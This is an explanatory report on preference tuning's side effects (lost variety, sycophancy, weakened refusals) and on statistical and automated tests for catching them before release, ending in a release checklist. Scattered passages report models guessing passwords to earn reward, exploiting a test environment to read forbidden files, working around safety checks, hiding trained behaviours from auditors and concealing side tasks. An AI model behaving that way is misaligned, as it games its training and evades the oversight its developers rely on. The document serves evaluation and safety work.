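One test of whether raters favor typical text used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. It covered 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers and measured typicality by average log-probability per token under an untuned model. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. In four other datasets, untuned models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 54 to 62% of pairs, but this is weaker evidence because those comparisons didn't hold correctness constant.

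Zhang and colleagues add the preference to the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α·log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the preference for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum policy gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β)·exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so among them tuning raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If α is zero, their relative probabilities don't change.

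Suppose a model compares time to a river in 60% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 10%. If all three metaphors are equally good and α is 0.1, raters would pick the river over the thief in 52% of comparisons and over the weaver in 54%.

| | River | Thief | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| β = 0.05 | 89% | 11% | 0.4% |

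At β = 0.1 the exponent is 2, so the three probabilities become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01 before rescaling. After rescaling, the weaver's probability is about 0.02, down from 0.1. A preference that raters would hardly notice in themselves is enough to cause this drop.

The HelpSteer estimates of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be compared directly with 0.1, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total, which gives an exponent of only about 1.06 at β = 0.1. The evidence that raters have this preference is therefore better than the evidence that it explains most of the narrowing in long answers.

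### How much variety is lost before preference tuning

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety in poems by Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Ai2 with a public checkpoint for each training stage. Their score for variety in meaning was 45.4% for the untuned model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports a broader comparison on 15 tasks, using two versions of OLMo 3 7B. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table gives each stage's loss of variety in meaning as a share of the untuned model's variety.

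| Model | Loss in SFT | Loss in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B, poems | 54% | 22% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

SFT caused the larger loss in all three. Think learned from the answers of only two teacher models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety at that stage and had little left for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT data came from more sources, but its SFT started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so it recovered some variety. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of the data from that of the starting point.

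In other measurements, preference tuning accounts for more of the loss of variety. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In OLMo 2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference tuning with DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by only 14.9% and DPO by 25.6%.

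Comparisons with an untuned model can also exaggerate the loss, because some of the untuned model's variety comes from failing to answer the question. *The One-Word Census* (2026) makes this point about its own results. It compared how 105 models answered 96 prompts in one word, then examined the training stages of several open models. Most of the shift towards the common answers happened during SFT, and DPO changed little. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the leading candidates, the untuned models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. SFT therefore mostly strengthened a preference that the models had learned in pretraining.

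Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can increase or reduce the variety in a model's answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models vary more than the data they are meant to match and others vary less, and SFT can move both towards the right level.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking several models instead of one may add little variety, because different models also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models each write 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower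 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without a good comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.1. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher than that. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river and a thief as metaphors for time. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

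Some of the effect remains even if this criticism is right. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also had 15 newer models write metaphors for time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Finding out whether models' answers are less varied than people's requires collecting human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but suspected that an AI had written most of the submissions.

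Jiang and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the similarity, but another of their results suggests how tuning could add to it. They collected 25 human ratings of each answer and compared them with the scores of six reward models. The scores matched the human ratings much less closely when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, and tuning amplifies the difference.

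### When less variety is an improvement

A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained when they counted only correct programs, and the rest came from making fewer errors. In mathematics 57 to 64% remained, and on a test of following format instructions 83% did, so much of the loss on those tasks affected correct answers too.

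Users may accept some loss of variety even in creative work. Tuning reduced the variety of the OLMo 3 models' stories by about 63%, but an AI judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the untuned model's in more than 97% of comparisons. This trade-off suits a person who wants only one story.

Consistency is a problem when the usual answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models kept giving the misconception.

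### What a prompt can recover

A tuned model may still be able to produce the missing answers. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. They reason that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is one particular joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. On creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary prompt. After DPO, the Tülu model retained 66.8% of the untuned model's variety with this method, compared with 23.8% with an ordinary prompt.

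Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, but most of the added variety may come from asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, a request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that also asking for probabilities helped little or reduced variety. On simple questions with many valid answers, up to 50 answers from GPT-4o covered 90% of the possibilities when the prompt asked only for all answers, and 84% when it also asked for probabilities.

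More varied text doesn't always contain more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled. But the effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that change was not statistically significant.

Prompting also has drawbacks. Users have to know to ask for several answers, long lists take more computing time, and smaller models tend to write worse answers when they have to produce several at once. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't solve the problem, but the only change they tested was to stop the Think model from writing out its reasoning. That lowered its accuracy without restoring variety, and we can learn little from that result about asking for a list.

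### Where the loss does damage

When people separately ask a tuned model to brainstorm on the same question, they may all receive the same few ideas. Each person sees a reasonable suggestion and can't tell that everyone else got it too.

Repetitive synthetic data can make a model trained on it worse. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then trained small models on them. Questions from an ordinary prompt lowered the small models' average accuracy on three benchmarks from 32.8% to 30.6%. Questions from a prompt that asked for a list raised it to 34.3% instead, and those from verbalized sampling raised it to 36.1%.

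Researchers who use models as simulated survey respondents need the right spread of opinions as well as plausible individual answers. If 60% of real people support a policy but the model supports it in 95% of its answers, adding more simulated respondents only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar use, in which models played people being urged to donate to charity, and found that verbalized sampling brought the simulated donations closer to the real ones.

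Further reinforcement learning needs variety because it can only reward answers that the model produces. If a correct approach appears in 5% of answers, a group of 16 samples has a 56% chance of including it. If tuning cuts that share to 0.5%, the chance falls to 8%. Lost variety also limits the benefit of repeated attempts. On HumanEval, OLMo 3 Think solved more problems than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%), which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to Think repeating the same solutions.

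### The test: count ideas in repeated answers

A team should sample at least 20 answers per prompt from both the SFT checkpoint and the preference-tuned model, with the same system prompt and temperature. Comparing the two isolates the effect of preference tuning, and sampling the untuned model as well shows how much variety SFT had already removed.

An AI model or a person then groups the answers by their main idea, without being told which model wrote them. Counting only different wordings would miss most of the problem. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, the Think model's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Embedding similarity is a useful extra measure, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea.

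The table shows invented results for one prompt, a request for a fundraising idea for a village library. A judge also marks each answer as acceptable or not.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20 | 20 |
| Different wordings | 20 | 20 |
| Different ideas | 8 | 3 |
| Pairs of answers that share an idea | 14% | 52% |
| Acceptable answers | 15 | 19 |
| Different ideas among acceptable answers | 6 | 3 |
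| Pairs of acceptable answers that share an idea | 17% | 50% |

Before tuning, the 20 answers contained eight ideas, which appeared 6, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. After tuning, they contained three, which appeared 14, 4 and 2 times. Twenty answers form 190 pairs, and the number of pairs that shared an idea rose from 26 to 98. Two of the lost ideas had appeared only in unacceptable answers, so losing them did no harm, but the number of ideas among acceptable answers still halved.

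The share of matching pairs is the better figure for comparing sets of acceptable answers, because a larger set tends to contain more ideas. It can also be used to compare a model's answers with just a few human answers per prompt. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) uses the average similarity between pairs to compare 50 answers from each model with about three from people. For measures of wording, the team should also cut the answers to equal length, as *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) does.

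Results from one prompt are weak evidence, because an idea that appears in 5% of answers will be missing from a set of 20 more than a third of the time. The team should use at least 100 prompts, calculate the change for each, and report the average separately for factual, creative and opinion questions. It should then raise the tuned model's temperature until its share of acceptable answers falls to the old model's level, and count again. If the missing ideas reappear, changing the temperature may be enough to restore variety.

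The team should not release a model that has lost variety if the product depends on varied answers, or if they plan to use the model to generate synthetic data, simulate respondents or do further reinforcement learning. They can release a general assistant and record the result if the loss is small on opinion questions and the model can still produce the missing ideas when a user asks for several.

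The team should start repairs at the stage that caused the loss. If SFT caused it, Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking example answers from more sources. If preference tuning caused it, the team can choose good but unusual answers as the preferred ones, which *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists among current remedies. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes versions of DPO that record a tie between equally good answers instead of forcing a winner. Using human-written answers as the preferred ones may not be enough. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) reports that doing this with DPO brought only limited gains in the variety of teaching methods.

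## What the cases share and a release procedure built from them

In most of the nine cases, a metric people were watching improved while the model got worse at something they weren't measuring. The table shows where each failure began, which signal looked good, what revealed the problem, and which test would have caught it before release.

| Case | Where it entered | What looked good | What revealed it | Test that would have caught it |
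|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo models refuse less | Pairs: labels that favoured compliance | General benchmark scores | Harmful requests run before and after DPO | Refusals in both directions, with format and fiction variants |
| Reward models favour length and jargon | Reward: shortcuts learned from the pairs | Leaderboard rank, for Llama 4 Maverick | Matched rewrites judged by people | Counterfactual pairs, and win rates with style held constant |
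| A length penalty makes a model overconfident | Reward: the correction itself | Shorter answers, steady multiple-choice scores | Open-ended trivia questions | Length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy, with and without the correction |
| Quality falls under too much optimisation | Optimisation | Rising reward | A score from outside training | Independent win rate at each checkpoint |
| DPO weakens refusals | Optimisation: a loss that depends only on the gap | Falling loss | Refusal rate on the training prompts | Separate curves for chosen and rejected answers, plus the intended behaviour |
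| GPT-4o flatters users | Reward: several changes combined | A/B test and automated tests | Complaints after release | Four sycophancy comparisons |
| GPT-5 models mention goblins | Reward for one personality, then probably reused answers | Nothing seemed alarming | Complaints about tone, then word counts | Word counts with and without the personality |
| Wrong answers convince raters | Pairs and reward: mistakes that raters missed | Raters' approval | Questions with known answers | False-acceptance rate |
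| Answers lose variety | SFT, then pairs and optimisation | Quality of single answers | Many answers to one prompt | Number of ideas in repeated answers |

In at least four cases, the misleading signal was what training optimised, or something closely related: the reward, the DPO loss, raters' approval and users' thumbs votes. Optimising a score usually improves it, so the improvement is weak evidence of a better model. Every release decision therefore needs at least one measure that training never used, such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

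Most of the failures also went unnoticed until someone compared two models. An 80% refusal rate means little until the team knows that it used to be 90%. The right comparison depends on what the team wants to know. Comparing the candidate with the SFT checkpoint isolates the effect of preference tuning, and comparing it with a second run that omits a new correction isolates the effect of that correction. Comparing it with the model users have now shows what the release will change for them.

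The cases differ most in their remedies. Correcting labels repaired much of the damage in OLMo 2, but the labels were already right in the experiment where DPO weakened refusals. Using an earlier checkpoint helps against overoptimisation, but not against a reward that was wrong from the start. The cases also differ in when a team can detect them. It can find bad labels and reward shortcuts before it trains anything, but it can detect lost variety only in the tuned model's answers.

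### Failures a team can name beforehand

GPT-4o's flattery was foreseeable, but OpenAI had no test for it. A team today can also foresee over-refusal, padding, overconfidence, overoptimisation, false acceptance and loss of variety, and write a test for each.

Nobody would have written a test for goblins or for fan fiction about dead fish, so a team can only find such habits by looking for differences without knowing in advance what they will be.

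Many failures fall between these extremes, because the team knows the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it. The trigger was a word limit in OLMo 2 and personal details in the experiment with simulated users. Varying each prompt helps, but four formats, five subjects, three kinds of user and two languages already make 120 combinations, and the trigger may not be among them.

For a named failure, a team can set a limit in advance and stop the release if the model exceeds it. A search for unknown changes instead produces a list of differences, and people have to decide which ones matter. Once they find a harmful change, they can name it and test every later model for it.

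### Setting limits and choosing sample sizes

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and the team wants to know if tuning has raised this to 4%. The number of prompts each model must answer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. With 2% and 4%, n is about 1,140.

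| Rate before | Rate after | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,320 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 |

Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because only the prompts on which the models differ provide information about the change. If every prompt that failed before tuning still fails afterwards, about 390 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 4%. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed.

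The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. If 1,140 prompts are 114 requests in ten wordings each, and results for wordings of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 207 independent prompts.

A common mistake is to pass a model because the test found no significant difference in failure rate. A small enough test will rarely find one, even if the model is worse. The team should instead decide on the largest rise in failure rate it would accept, and pass the model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for that rise is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 2 percentage points and both models fail on 2% of the test prompts. With 300 prompts, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.2 points, so the team can't rule out an unacceptable rise.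 With 1,140 prompts, the margin is about 1.1 points, and the model passes.

The same caution applies to a test with no failures. Zero failures in 300 independent samples is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1%, because a model with that rate would show no failures in about 5% of such tests. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 samples with no failures.

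Running many tests creates the opposite problem, false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the level to 0.25% for each test brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,170 prompts per model. Repeating only the failed tests on new prompts also reduces the chance to about 5%, but if each round catches a real rise 80% of the time, both rounds will catch it only 64% of the time. For a serious danger, the team should therefore use a larger sample in the second round or treat the first failure as a reason to stop.

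The limit should be based on the expected harm. If a product receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a 2-point rise in compliance means 200 more harmful answers a day. The team also needs a fixed limit, because a model that gets 2 points worse in each of five releases could pass every comparison with the current model and still end up 10 points worse.

### Searching for changes nobody predicted

Automated checkpoint comparison looks for differences between two models without starting from a list of suspected faults. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had one AI model propose differences and another test them.

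The method sorts prompts into groups by topic and has both models answer each prompt. For each group, an AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ. A second AI model then receives this description and new answers from the same group, without being told which model wrote each answer. It scores how well each answer fits each side of the description. If the scores separate the two models better than chance, the description passes.

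Because the method tests many descriptions at once, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to keep the false-discovery rate, the expected share of accepted findings that are false, at or below 5%. This is less strict than trying to avoid every false alarm. The procedure starts from each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least that strong if nothing had changed. With m tests, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, then accepts the k findings with the smallest p-values.

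To check that the method works, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In all four runs for each persona, at least one accepted description identified it, even though the runs used only prompts about other personas. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona. The personas changed the model's behavior strongly, and a run counted as a success if even one group revealed the persona.

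The researchers then compared three pairs of models with more realistic differences, though none came from preference tuning. In one pair, they had edited ten facts in a Llama model, some about places such as Albania's capital. The edited model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, while a conventional yes-or-no test showed almost no change. In another pair, developers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. Prompts about personality and values revealed no differences, but prompts about people and other named subjects showed that the model had become vaguer and less accurate. A team's findings therefore depend heavily on its choice of prompts.

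The method is cheap, at about $0.09 per description, or $18 for the 200 descriptions in each of these comparisons. It is much less sensitive to rare habits. The measure of separation is the AUC, which is the AUROC of the calibration tests applied to the judge's scores, so 0.5 means that they don't separate the two models at all. If the models differ only in how often they show one habit, and the judge always recognises it,

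AUC = 0.5 + (difference between the two rates)/2

The weakest differences that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a habit becoming 14 percentage points more common. A rise from 2% to 6% gives an AUC of only 0.52. Counting words over thousands of answers would catch that rise much more easily, if the habit involves particular words.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for changes before they appear in any answer. At each position in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers run both models over 1,000 ordinary web texts and compare the logits at the first 30 positions of each text. At each position, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then count which tokens are listed most often.

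This can reveal a word that neither model would normally write. If tuning makes "goblin" ten times as likely, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the word will still be missing from most samples of answers. But its score will have risen by about 2.3 relative to the other words' scores, which may be enough to put it on the list at thousands of positions.

The researchers tried this on a Llama model that others had trained first to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", which matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. Spanish and multilingual texts produced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

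The list gives only topics, so someone who sees "Kotlin", a programming language, still has to find out what the model now does with it. Sycophancy may not show up as any distinctive word. The two models must also share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, as two checkpoints from the same run normally do. Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as a first step in an audit and acknowledge that they tested it in a limited range of settings.

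A team can also give the whole search to an AI agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deference to users who are wrong, and trained each version not to reveal it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

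| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of test conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that makes the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| Average over all tools, on the type of model that was hardest to audit | 22.2% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. When given the Petri summaries, it sent the model about a third as many questions, many of them about suspicions taken from the summaries. It also ignored useful tools, never using a simpler text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered one. When a separate model wrote varied inputs and ran them automatically, the same technique performed best of all.

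Making a model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's is particularly useful for finding behaviour aimed at a few users. Some versions gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write as the user, the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator knew whom to imitate. It then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the four types of model.

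These success rates may not carry over to preference tuning. Accidental side effects should be easier to find than behaviours a model has learned to conceal, and a team with both checkpoints has more information than the investigator, which questioned only the altered model. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that deliberately planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. The investigator identified deference to wrong users in only 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat. A direct sycophancy test is a far more reliable way to detect a failure the team already knows to look for.

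### Lost skills

Preference tuning can also weaken mathematics, coding or instruction following, even when the preference pairs don't involve those skills. These losses depend on the data. In the experiment with Baichuan2 models, DPO made the smaller model worse at mathematics when the pairs came from other sources and better when they were built from its own answers.

Broad multiple-choice tests are a weak safeguard, because MMLU scores did not reflect the accuracy lost to the length penalty or, for most models, to warmth training.

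Accuracy tests should also count right answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions to be answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 did. It therefore gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. A team that counted only right answers would have recorded an improvement. The comparison covers all the differences between the two models, so it doesn't show what preference tuning contributed.

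A program can easily check all three skills by comparing math answers with the correct ones, running code against tests, and checking whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit or a required heading. Instruction following needs its own test because a model can solve a problem correctly and still ignore the requested format. For coding, the team should record success with one attempt and with several, since a model whose answers have become less varied may succeed more often with one attempt but less often with several.

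These tests need many questions. If a model answers about 60% correctly, measuring a change to within 2 points takes about 4,600 questions per model when the two models' results are unrelated. About 960 are enough if both models answer the same questions and, on 10% of them, one is right and the other wrong. A small public benchmark is too small to rule out a loss of 2 or 3 points, though it can reveal a large drop.

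### How the leading companies report their checks

Developers of large models describe many of their release tests in system cards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an automated audit of the model's behaviour and compared the results with those of earlier models. The audit found a "slight regression" in overall misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Opus 5, but an improvement over Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 went along with misuse more readily than Opus 5 did, but ignored explicit constraints less often than previous models. Anthropic released the model. Whether it had got worse depended on the earlier model and the behaviour being compared, so a team has to choose both before it sees the results.

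Anthropic had earlier released Claude Fable 5 despite some regressions in its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The company dealt with these largely by changing the system prompt on its own website. That change protects only people using a product with that prompt, so a team that relies on a system prompt fix should test the model with and without the prompt.

The September card also describes a fault in the rewards themselves. During reinforcement learning for computer use, some tasks showed a login screen but gave the model no password, and the training rewarded it for guessing one. Staff noticed this while reading training episodes. When they built a new test for the behaviour, every production Claude model tried to guess a password in every task. Anthropic then examined all its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and temporarily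 removed them from future training. The response resembles OpenAI's repair of the goblin reward, which also came too late for a model already in training, although this case did not involve preference tuning. Anthropic had checked new tasks before using them, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find the tricks. A team should therefore repeat its reward checks when the policy improves.

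Other problems were found only by outside testers or by monitoring real use. An outside partner found that, in one of thousands of trials, the model had exploited a flaw in a test environment to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Monitoring inside Anthropic also caught the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

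OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra includes one comparison of the kind that the OLMo failures show is needed. It compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on both unsafe requests and needless refusals of harmless ones, using difficult requests from real use and from testers who tried to provoke failures. OpenAI reports a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on the other.

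The tests themselves can be faulty. On 22 September 2026, more than two weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier run. It also updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions. A team can catch some configuration errors by first running the current model and checking that it gets its known score again. If a test changes, the team has to rerun the current model on the new version too, or its score can't be compared with the new model's.

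A low count of bad behaviour is also less reassuring if the model can hide it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing secret side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, raises the same concern about OpenAI's model, which attempts less misbehaviour but has become better at concealing it.

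Both companies have also limited who gets a new model first, or at all. A limited set of organisations received OpenAI's Astra a few days before paying ChatGPT users did (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2, the form with looser safeguards, to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). That restriction guards against misuse, but it doesn't test for side effects, because Fable 5.2 gives everyone the same underlying model. Mowshowitz's review of the release's system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists sections on cheating during training, pilot use, an automated audit and testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, so Anthropic has kept the same broad approach.

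Users can compare released models to see what has changed, but not which stage of training changed it. To find that out, a team needs its own SFT checkpoint.

### The release checklist

The four tables below list the tests in the order a team would run them. The limits are examples, and each team should adjust them to the harm a failure would do in its product. Before training starts, the team should write down its limits and run the later tests on the SFT checkpoint and the current model, so that nobody can choose a limit to suit the result. The last column shows whether a small team with a modest computing budget can run the test.

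#### Before training

| Check | Measure | Compare with | Limit | If it fails | Small team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal labels | Wrong labels among pairs in which exactly one answer refuses | The team's written policy | No systematic error in a sample of 300 | Correct the pairs before training | Yes |
| Chosen answers | Safety and quality | The SFT model's own answers | Chosen answers at least as good | Replace the pairs | Yes |
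| Reward shortcuts | Skew and miscalibration on counterfactual pairs | Human judges | Skew within 10 points of the judges' | Repair the reward before training | For one or two features |
| Reward for agreement | Average of exp(r/β) for agreeing and correcting answers | Agreeing against correcting | No higher for agreeing answers | Add a penalty or change the reward | Yes |

A failure at this stage delays training but doesn't yet block a release. These checks come first because correcting the data takes fewer resources than repeating a training run. With DPO, the two reward checks have to wait for the tuned model.

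#### During training

| Check | Measure | Compare with | Limit | If it fails | Small team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (DPO) | Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, separately | SFT checkpoint | None: a fall in the chosen answers is a warning | Read new answers to the affected prompts | Yes |
| Overoptimisation | Independent win rate against KL divergence | SFT checkpoint | Within the margin of error of the best checkpoint | Use an earlier checkpoint; block if none beats SFT | Yes, with an AI judge |
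| Highest rewards | Answers or training episodes that earned the most reward | Judgement of a person reading them | No pattern that the team would reject | Stop the run and correct the reward | Yes |

Reading the highest-scoring answers is one of the easiest checks here, and it would have exposed the refusals disguised as essays that an AI judge scored highly. The team should repeat it throughout the run, since a stronger policy may learn tricks that an earlier checkpoint couldn't.

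#### On the finished candidate

| Check | Measure | Compare with | Limit | Blocks release? | Small team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Harmful compliance and needless refusals, separately | SFT and current models | Interval for each rise entirely below 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Stated opinions, pushback, weak work, long conversations | Current model | Interval for each rise entirely below 3 points | Yes | The first two |
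| Accuracy and confidence | Open-ended accuracy, ECE and AUROC | SFT model, and a run without any new correction | Interval for the drop in accuracy below 3 points; no clear rise in ECE | Yes | Yes, except the extra run |
| Skills | Mathematics, coding and instruction following | SFT and current models | Interval for each drop entirely below 3 points | Yes, if users rely on the skill | Yes |
| False acceptance | Wrong answers that raters approve, by type of user | SFT model | No clear rise in any group | Yes | No: it needs many raters |
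| Style | Win rate with length and format held constant | Current model | Interval entirely above 50% | No, but any claim of better quality fails | Yes |
| Variety | Shared ideas among acceptable answers | SFT model | Set by the product's need for variety | Only if the product depends on it | Yes |
| Verbal habits | Word counts, repeated on new prompts | Current model | No unexplained rise in both rounds | Only if a harmful change accompanies it | Yes |
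| Unknown changes | Logit comparison and tested descriptions | SFT and current models | None: people judge each finding | Only if a follow-up test fails | Yes |
| Testers' impressions | Conversations that several testers find wrong | Current model | No unresolved shared concern | Delays release until tested | Yes, with colleagues |

The candidate must be the complete product, with its final system prompt, memory and safeguards. If the team changes any of these after the tests, it has to run the blocking tests again, because the changes behind GPT-4o's flattery had each looked beneficial alone. The team also has to rerun them after repairing the model, since correcting one behaviour often changed another.

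The search for unknown changes should start with word counts and the logit comparison, which need few resources. Tested descriptions can then capture differences in tone or reasoning that don't depend on single words. Each finding needs a direct test on new prompts before anyone acts on it, because a description can distinguish two models and still get some details wrong. An investigating agent is worth adding if there is time, but a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing changed.

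A team that lacks the resources for the full false-acceptance test can run a smaller version. Two or three colleagues judge 100 answers to problems with known solutions, under a time limit and without knowing which model wrote them. This version can detect only a large rise in the false-acceptance rate, so a good result shouldn't reassure the team much.

#### In a limited release

| Check | Measure | Compare with | Limit | If it fails | Small team? |
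|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures in real use | Rates found by a classifier and checked by hand | Current model over the same days | The limits used before release | Restore the old model | For a sample of conversations |
| Complaints | New themes, and their rate per 10,000 conversations | Current model | No new theme left unread for more than a day | Stop adding users | Yes |
| Rare serious incidents | Confirmed cases | Records of the current model | Zero | Stop adding users and investigate | Yes, if it can monitor use |
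| User ratings | Votes and return visits | Current model | No clear fall | Stop adding users; a rise can't outweigh another failure | Yes |

The team should assign users to the new or old model at random, because volunteers may differ from everyone else. It should also count users as well as conversations, since one person's 50 conversations aren't independent. If a fault affects one in 1,000 conversations, a release that reaches 3,000 has a 95% chance of producing it at least once, but a person or an automated check still has to recognise it. Detecting faults that build up over weeks, such as growing reliance on the model, requires a longer trial that keeps some users on the old version.

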